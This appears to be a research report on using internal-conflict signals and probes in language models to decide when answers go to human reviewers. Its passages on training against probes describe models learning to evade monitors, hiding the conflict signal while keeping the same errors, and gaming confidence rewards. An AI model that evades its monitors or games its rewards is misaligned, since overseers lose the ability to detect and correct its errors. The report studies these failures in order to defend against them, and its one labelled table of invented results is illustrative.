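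The full system reduced false claims by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the model making fewer errors by itself. Another 13 points came from fixing or retracting claims, and 35 came from the effect of these changes on the rest of the answer. The same monitoring and inserted changes reduced the untrained model's false claims by roughly 31%. Much of the benefit therefore came from the external monitor, even though it missed 44% of the trained model's false claims.

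Rewarding a model for its probe scores could teach it to fool the probes. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it read the new text, so the trained model couldn't raise its reward merely by changing its own activations. After training, the probes chose retractions and corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the original's.

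Optimising the probe's score directly is riskier. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that doing so badly weakened the original detector of reward hacking (a model exploiting flaws in its reward), even when the hacking stopped. Refitting a linear probe restored detection. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) also reports that new probes separated harmful from harmless text almost as well after such training as before.

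These experiments concern harmful behaviour rather than competing answers, but they suggest that a model rewarded for showing little conflict may learn to hide the signal while making the same mistakes. Developers who use a conflict measure as a warning should therefore keep it out of the reward.

### A proposed recipe

The evidence favours starting with an external gate, because an operator can change its threshold, refit it and test it with and without conflict. The studies above tested only parts of the procedure proposed below.

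| Step | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| 1. Collect the model's own answers and label them right or wrong | Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this for factual questions |
| 2. Compute output confidence and one conflict measure in the same run | Many studies tested output confidence; the conflict measure below is untested as a predictor of wrong answers |
| 3. Fit one gate without conflict and another with it | Li, Ma and Wang made this comparison for hidden states, but not for conflict |
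| 4. Set the threshold from the costs of errors and reviews | DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested the rule with an accuracy figure in the prompt |
| 5. Refit the gate after every model update | Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this for probes, but not for conflict |
| 6. Show the reviewer both candidate answers | None of the training studies above tested this |

In step 1, the answers should come from the prompts and settings that the deployed system will use. Fitting the gates, calibrating their probabilities and running the final test should each use a separate set of questions.

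For step 2, one option is to adapt the method that Nguyen and colleagues used for answering and abstaining. Take the model's two most probable answers and split the difference between their logits into the contributions of individual components, at the first token where the answers differ. Let $S_+$ be the total push towards the leading answer and $S_-$ the total push towards the other, both as positive numbers. The conflict score is

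$$K = \min(S_+,\ S_-)$$

Apart from constant terms, the final margin is $S_+ - S_-$. Pushes of 3 and 1 give the same margin as pushes of 12 and 10, but $K$ is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second. A high $K$ alone isn't a reason to defer.

The two gates in step 3 can both be logistic regressions. One uses the top probability, margin, entropy and agreement across samples, and the other adds $K$ to these. A third gate with a general probe on the hidden state would show whether measuring conflict is worth the extra effort. If the general probe does as well, it's the simpler choice.

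After step 4, the gates should be compared by their total cost on the test questions. Detecting a small gain will take a large test set. Suppose adding $K$ makes the gate defer another 5% of questions, and the model would have got 15% of those wrong. Each extra review costs 5 and prevents an average error cost of 7.5, for a net gain of 2.5. Because most of these reviews prevent no error and a few save 50, it takes about 200 of them for the gain to exceed two standard errors, which requires a test set of roughly 4,000 questions.

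Step 5 requires new answers as well as new activations, because an update changes which questions the model gets right. Reviewers' decisions on deferred cases can supply some of the labels, but the operator also needs labels for a random sample of the answers the gate let through.

For step 6, the reviewer should see the reason for the deferral along with the two answers. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) describes a similar system, which explains the conflicting evidence to users when its generated answers clash and tells users it lacks knowledge when they point to "I don't know". A reviewer choosing between Canberra and Sydney needs to check one fact, but a reviewer whose model has no good candidate has to research the question from scratch. The display should also allow for a third answer, because both candidates may be wrong.

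## Tests of a deferral policy under changed conditions and with human reviewers

Adding a measure of internal conflict to a deferral gate is worthwhile if it lowers the combined burden of errors and reviews. A test on questions like those used to fit the gate can't show whether it will do so in deployment, where the system will get questions on new subjects, the developer will update the model, and reviewers will have limited time and make mistakes.

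### New subjects

Detectors that rely on a small set of neurons transfer badly from one subject to another. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, predicted errors from fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in the MLP blocks of five models, using six kinds of task: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and finding vulnerable code. The average AUROC was 0.783 when they trained and tested a detector on the same kind of task, but 0.563 when they tested it on a different kind. Transfer between law and science was better, at about 0.7 in both directions. In one model, a detector trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral questions, so it usually rated right answers as riskier than wrong ones.

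These tasks differ in format as well as subject. In the finance task, for example, the model classifies the sentiment of a sentence, while in the code task it judges whether a program has a flaw. If most of a model's mistakes on one task are "yes" answers, a detector may learn to recognise "yes" instead of mistakes, and will then fail on a task where most mistakes are "no". This could explain some of the reversed rankings. A score that compares a model's top two answers, whatever they are, might avoid this problem, but the probes for knowledge conflict described earlier also transferred poorly between domains.

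A detector that ranks cases well on a new subject may still need a new threshold. In *HalluScan* (2026), 93% of the science answers contained false or unsupported statements, compared with 2.5% of the common-sense answers. The F1 score combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of errors caught. Thresholds chosen on subjects with many errors had an F1 score of only 0.06 on the common-sense answers, while flagging every answer would have scored 0.05.

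The cost rule has the same problem. Suppose wrong answers are half as likely as right ones to show no conflict. If the model's overall error rate is 15%, 8% of answers without conflict are wrong, and at the earlier costs of 5 per review and 50 per error, the system should give them without review. On a subject where the error rate is 30%, 18% of answers without conflict are wrong, and the system should defer them. The conflict signal separates right from wrong answers equally well in both cases. An operator therefore needs some labelled answers from each new subject, even if the detector transfers perfectly.

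### New models and the consistency of circuits

A probe fitted to one model can't simply be reused on another, because the same position in two networks may have different functions. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a signal based on how much each attention head attends to the source text. For head 13 in layer 30, the signal was near its maximum in Llama-2-7B and near zero in Mistral-7B. Across all 1,024 matching head positions, the correlation between the two models was 0.04.

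LEMON is a monitor that reads a model's attention maps and token probabilities as the model writes. It ignores the order of the attention heads within a layer. It was trained on five models and tested on a sixth, with each of the six used once as the test model. The table shows how well several methods detected unsupported statements.

| Method | Average AUROC on the unseen model |
|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states, trained on other models | 0.514 |
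| Token probability, untrained | 0.598 |
| LEMON with token probabilities only | 0.645 |
| LEMON with attention maps only | 0.656 |
| LEMON with both | 0.694 |

About half of LEMON's lead over raw token probability comes from training a network on those probabilities, and the other half, about 0.05, from the attention maps. This is evidence that internal signals can add to output confidence in a model the monitor wasn't trained on, although attention maps don't measure conflict between answers. LEMON also kept its lead on ten further models and two new datasets, with an average AUROC of 0.677 compared with 0.538 for token probability. An AUROC below 0.7 still leaves many errors undetected. Bar-Shalom and colleagues found that a few labelled examples from the new model improved the results.

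The conflict score proposed in the previous section, the smaller of the total pushes towards the top two answers, doesn't require matching heads between models. But models differ in how many components they have and how strongly those components push. A score of 10 may be high in one model and ordinary in another, so the gate would need refitting for each model.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) describes probes on a separate observer model that reads the finished answer. The probes' AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering from a dataset not used in training, and their results were weaker on dialogue and summaries. The observer's internals can't record conflict inside the model that wrote the answer, so its probe would be a good control for a conflict gate. If the probe catches the same errors as the gate, the gate's success probably isn't due to conflict.

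A gate that uses component contributions also depends on the same components mattering from one question to the next. Li and Subramani tested this by finding the most important 10% of components for each of 1,000 examples of a task, then listing those that appeared for at least half the examples. The list covered a median of 88.6% of the components found for a single example with one method and 78.4% with another. For individual neurons, the figures were only 3.9% and 4.5%.

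Whole heads and MLP blocks are therefore a steadier basis for a gate than single neurons, but the components chosen depend heavily on the method. For the same task, the two methods' shared lists had only 23% of their combined components in common. With the first method, the lists for two different tasks had 56% in common. A developer who uses a fixed list of components should check that the gate still works when another method chooses the list.

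### Training against the signal

Rewarding a model for low measured conflict could hide the signal without removing the error. Suppose the total push is 12 towards Sydney and 10 towards Canberra. The model answers Sydney, which is wrong, and the conflict score is 10. Training could correct the answer by strengthening the push towards Canberra, but it could instead weaken both pushes, to 3 and 1. The model would still answer Sydney by a margin of 2, but the conflict score would fall to 1 and the gate would no longer flag the error.

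Training can weaken the pushes toward both competing answers on any question, including those the model has no way to answer correctly. This may be easier than supplying the missing knowledge. Wehner and Fritz (2025) note in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* that researchers have observed models learning to evade monitors used in their training while the unwanted behaviour continued.

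Rewards for verbal confidence can fail in a similar way. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that models rewarded only for accurate confidence ended up with almost no right answers. A model can get a perfect score by answering wrongly and stating a confidence near zero. In *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), a model that had first learned to answer well was then trained on confidence alone. Its reward rose, but its responses became very short, and some only asked for more context. Rewarding correct answers at the same time can prevent this, but it wouldn't necessarily protect a measure of internal conflict, because weakening the pushes toward both competing answers leaves accuracy unchanged.

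The main safeguard is a detector held out of training. Wehner and Fritz tested this on toxic language in a 1-billion-parameter model. They used a probe to pick the least and most toxic of five responses to each prompt, then trained the model to prefer the least toxic. After training, held-out probes detected toxicity with an AUROC of 0.938, and probes fitted to the trained model reached 0.926. When a separate text classifier picked the responses instead, the figures were 0.866 and 0.770.

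A detector can therefore become less accurate even when training doesn't target it, so a decline doesn't prove evasion. The results come from a single run of each method and concern toxicity, which is easy to see in the text, so they are weak evidence about what would happen to a measure of conflict.

A held-out detector can also share the weaknesses of the one used in training. If both measure component contributions at the same token, the same change to the model may hide conflict from both. A different kind of measurement, such as lens readings, would be a better choice. Developers also shouldn't use the held-out detector to choose between versions of the model, because repeatedly selecting versions with low scores is a form of training pressure. If measured conflict falls, they should check labelled answers to see whether errors fell too.

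Prasad and colleagues used probes to reward a model for correcting false claims. Because a model could reduce its false claims by making fewer claims overall, they compared the number of claims per response, which was 63.6 before training and 63.4 after.

A detector that still separates valid from invalid conclusions after training may need a new threshold. Bottman and Oblomkov kept a probe from before training, and it still ranked conclusions well afterwards in the simpler version of their task, with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99. Negative scores had originally marked conclusions as invalid, but after training, invalid conclusions averaged between 2 and 13 and valid ones between 22 and 27. A gate using the original cutoff of zero would have accepted many invalid conclusions.

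### Planting and removing a conflict

An intervention test can show whether a gate responds to conflict or to something that usually accompanies it. The experimenter starts with questions the model answers correctly and adds a passage that supports a wrong answer, which should increase deferral. Replacing the wrong answer in that passage with the right one removes the conflict, so deferral should fall again. Rewording the passage without changing its meaning should make no difference.

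The table shows invented results for two gates on the same 400 questions.

| Prompt | Gate A defers | Gate B defers |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 12% | 12% |
| With a passage supporting the wrong answer | 41% | 39% |
| With the right answer in the same passage | 11% | 38% |
| With the wrong-answer passage reworded | 40% | 40% |

Both gates defer more often when the experimenter adds a passage that conflicts with the model's answer. Gate B defers just as often when the passage agrees with the answer, so it is probably responding to the added text rather than to the conflict. Adding only conflicting passages would not have revealed this.

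Average deferral rates can also hide changes on individual questions. Gate A deferred 164 questions with the original wrong-answer passage and 160 with the reworded one, but the rewording might have added 30 deferrals and removed 34, changing 16% of the decisions. The experimenter should therefore count every question whose decision changed. The answer options should also stay the same, since adding an option can itself make a model abstain.

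A conflicting passage will often lower output confidence too, so a gate without any conflict measure might pass the whole test. The most informative questions are those where the passage barely changes output confidence. If deferral still rises on these questions, the conflict measure adds information that output confidence doesn't provide. If the model confidently copies the wrong answer and the gate doesn't react, the policy will miss errors of that kind.

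Experimenters can also change the conflict directly by weakening the components that support one answer. They should first check that these components affect the answer. Vaddi and Vaddi set the neurons that best predicted errors to zero, but the error rate changed by only 0.2 percentage points. Those neurons could still help detect errors, but switching them off would be a poor way to remove the cause of an error.

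Another useful comparison is with a predictor that reads only the text. Anthropic tested AI agents that had to judge whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Some had tools for reading the model's activations, including a sparse autoencoder, but none of these did better than an agent that saw only the transcript. The task differs from deciding when to defer, but the result suggests that access to a model's internals may not help.

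### Auditing answers that nobody reviewed

In normal use, reviewers see only deferred cases, so the operator has to audit a random sample of the rest.

Suppose reviewers check 300 answers and find no errors. If the true error rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For any sample with no errors, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the sample size. One error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and three to about 2.6%.

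An error rate of 1% could still matter. If the system answers 10,000 questions a month, up to about 99 answers could be wrong, at a total cost of nearly 5,000, compared with 1,500 for the audit. The basic cost rule allows an error rate of 10%, so a smaller audit of 29 answers is enough to check it, provided none of them is wrong.

The limit applies only to the whole set the operator sampled from. If 5% of the answered questions are about law, a sample of 300 will contain about 15 of them. Finding no errors in those 15 shows only that the error rate on legal questions is below 18%. An operator worried about a particular group should sample it separately. One such group is answers with high output confidence and no measured conflict, because neither signal flags them.

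Agreement among a model's answers can be misleading. Saketos and colleagues sampled 20 answers from Qwen3-4B to each question in a set of medical exam questions. When all 20 agreed, the model was right only 79% of the time, so an audit of 300 such answers would find about 63 errors.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they catch only 80%, finding no errors in 300 answers puts the limit at about 1.2%. Reviewers should preferably answer each question before seeing the model's answer, which could influence them.

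### When reviewers are busy

In the main experiments by Saketos and colleagues, a queue for expert review lowers the threshold for answering. An error carries a penalty of 1, a review 0.25, and each waiting case 0.03 per round. Without the waiting penalty, the system should defer any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. But the experts finish a review in only 35% of rounds, so even a case that joins an empty queue adds an average waiting penalty of about 0.056. This lowers the threshold to at most 69.4%, and it falls further as the queue grows. If an answer has a 72% chance of being right, the system should therefore defer it when an expert is always free, but give the answer itself when the case would have to wait for this team.

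A new question arrives in every round, so in the long run the experts can review at most 35% of the questions. A signal that flags half of all cases, as abandoned answers did in the maths experiments, would overload the experts. The gate therefore needs to rank the flagged cases by how much a review would save. The experiments used simulated experts who were always right, so they don't show whether real reviewers become less accurate as their queue grows.

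A deferral policy can send most cases to human reviewers. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a classifier of digestive-tract images was 68.3% accurate after a change in image resolution. Keeping only the 25% of cases with the least uncertainty raised accuracy to 85.2%, but the other 75% had to go to experts. Even with that higher accuracy, the classifier found only 61.1% of the abnormal cases among those it kept, and missing an abnormal case is the most serious kind of error.

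Adding more signals doesn't always change which cases a system defers. *Governing Clinical AI Deployment* tested a rule on past records from intensive care. It let a prediction stand without review when

$$0.60\,C + 0.44\,E + 0.16\,S \ge 0.70$$

where $C$ is output confidence, $E$ is the quality of the explanation and $S$ is agreement with clinical guidelines. Within each model, the rule made the same decision as a threshold on confidence alone in at least 99.4% of cases.

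This happened because $E$ and $S$ acted as fixed adjustments for each model. For example, if $E$ is 0.5 and $S$ is 0.8 for every patient, the rule only requires $C$ to be at least 0.59. When the researchers chose new weights to improve the rule, they kept only confidence. A conflict signal would be just as redundant if it barely varied between cases with the same output confidence.

Neither clinical system used internal conflict as a signal for deferring. Their results also describe the predictions the systems kept, not how well doctors would have handled the deferred cases.

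### What reviewers do with two candidate answers

Seeing both candidate answers could help reviewers find the disputed fact, but experiments suggest they may not use the disagreement well. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system. Some saw only its overall advice, while others also saw separate assessments based on the photos and the car's specifications.

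The experiment deliberately kept the system's accuracy at 75% whether or not the two assessments agreed. Seeing agreement still made people more likely to follow the advice. Seeing disagreement didn't change people's decisions, so it didn't help them catch errors. In a real system, agreement might be a good reason for more trust. But deferred cases would mostly involve disagreement, which made no difference when people saw it in the experiment. Mishra and colleagues suggest telling people what disagreement means for the system's reliability and explaining the conflict itself.

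Showing a reviewer two answers can also reinforce the reviewer's own mistake. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams received advice from two AI systems. Overall, teams failed to adopt correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them. When one of the systems agreed with a team's wrong answer, the rate rose to 64.5%. A reviewer who already believes that Sydney is Australia's capital may likewise feel confirmed on seeing Sydney on the screen, even with Canberra beside it.

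Some evidence favours showing reviewers an alternative answer. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that people relied too much on panels of AI advisers that all agreed, and that a single dissenting answer partly reduced the pressure to conform. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which evidence for an alternative to the AI's answer reduced over-reliance. Reviewers may therefore benefit more from evidence for each candidate than from the two answers alone.

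Human reviewers also need to be able to reject both competing answers. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that wrong advice made people more confident and less willing to withhold an answer. When accuracy earned no reward, people with AI advice answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right. Rewarding accuracy made them rely on the advice less.

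Showing reviewers the model's competing answers can save time but still increase the total cost. Suppose the model is right on 70% of deferred cases, and reviewers working alone are right on 90% at a cost of 5 per review. If each error costs 50, the average cost per case is 10. If showing both answers cuts the review cost to 3 but lowers accuracy to 85%, the average rises to 10.5. Either kind of review still costs less than letting the model answer, which averages 15. A trial should therefore randomly assign reviewers to see no answer, one answer or two, and record both their accuracy and the time they take.

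Deferral can also change how people treat the answers they receive. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a series of personal finance decisions. One AI adviser always gave advice, and another withheld it on some decisions chosen at random. The advice from both was equally good. People who considered themselves experts accepted more advice from the adviser that sometimes withheld it, while those who didn't tended to accept less. A deferral policy could therefore improve a system's answers and still make some users less likely to follow them.

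None of these experiments used a language model's internal conflict to choose which cases people saw. A field trial could test this by randomly assigning cases to a gate with or without the conflict measure, then comparing the final errors and the reviewers' time. The trial would also need audits of the tasks that each agent completed alone, because how often an agent asks for help doesn't show how many errors it makes on the other tasks. Two agents might each ask on 5% of tasks, while one makes errors on 1% of the rest and the other on 20%.
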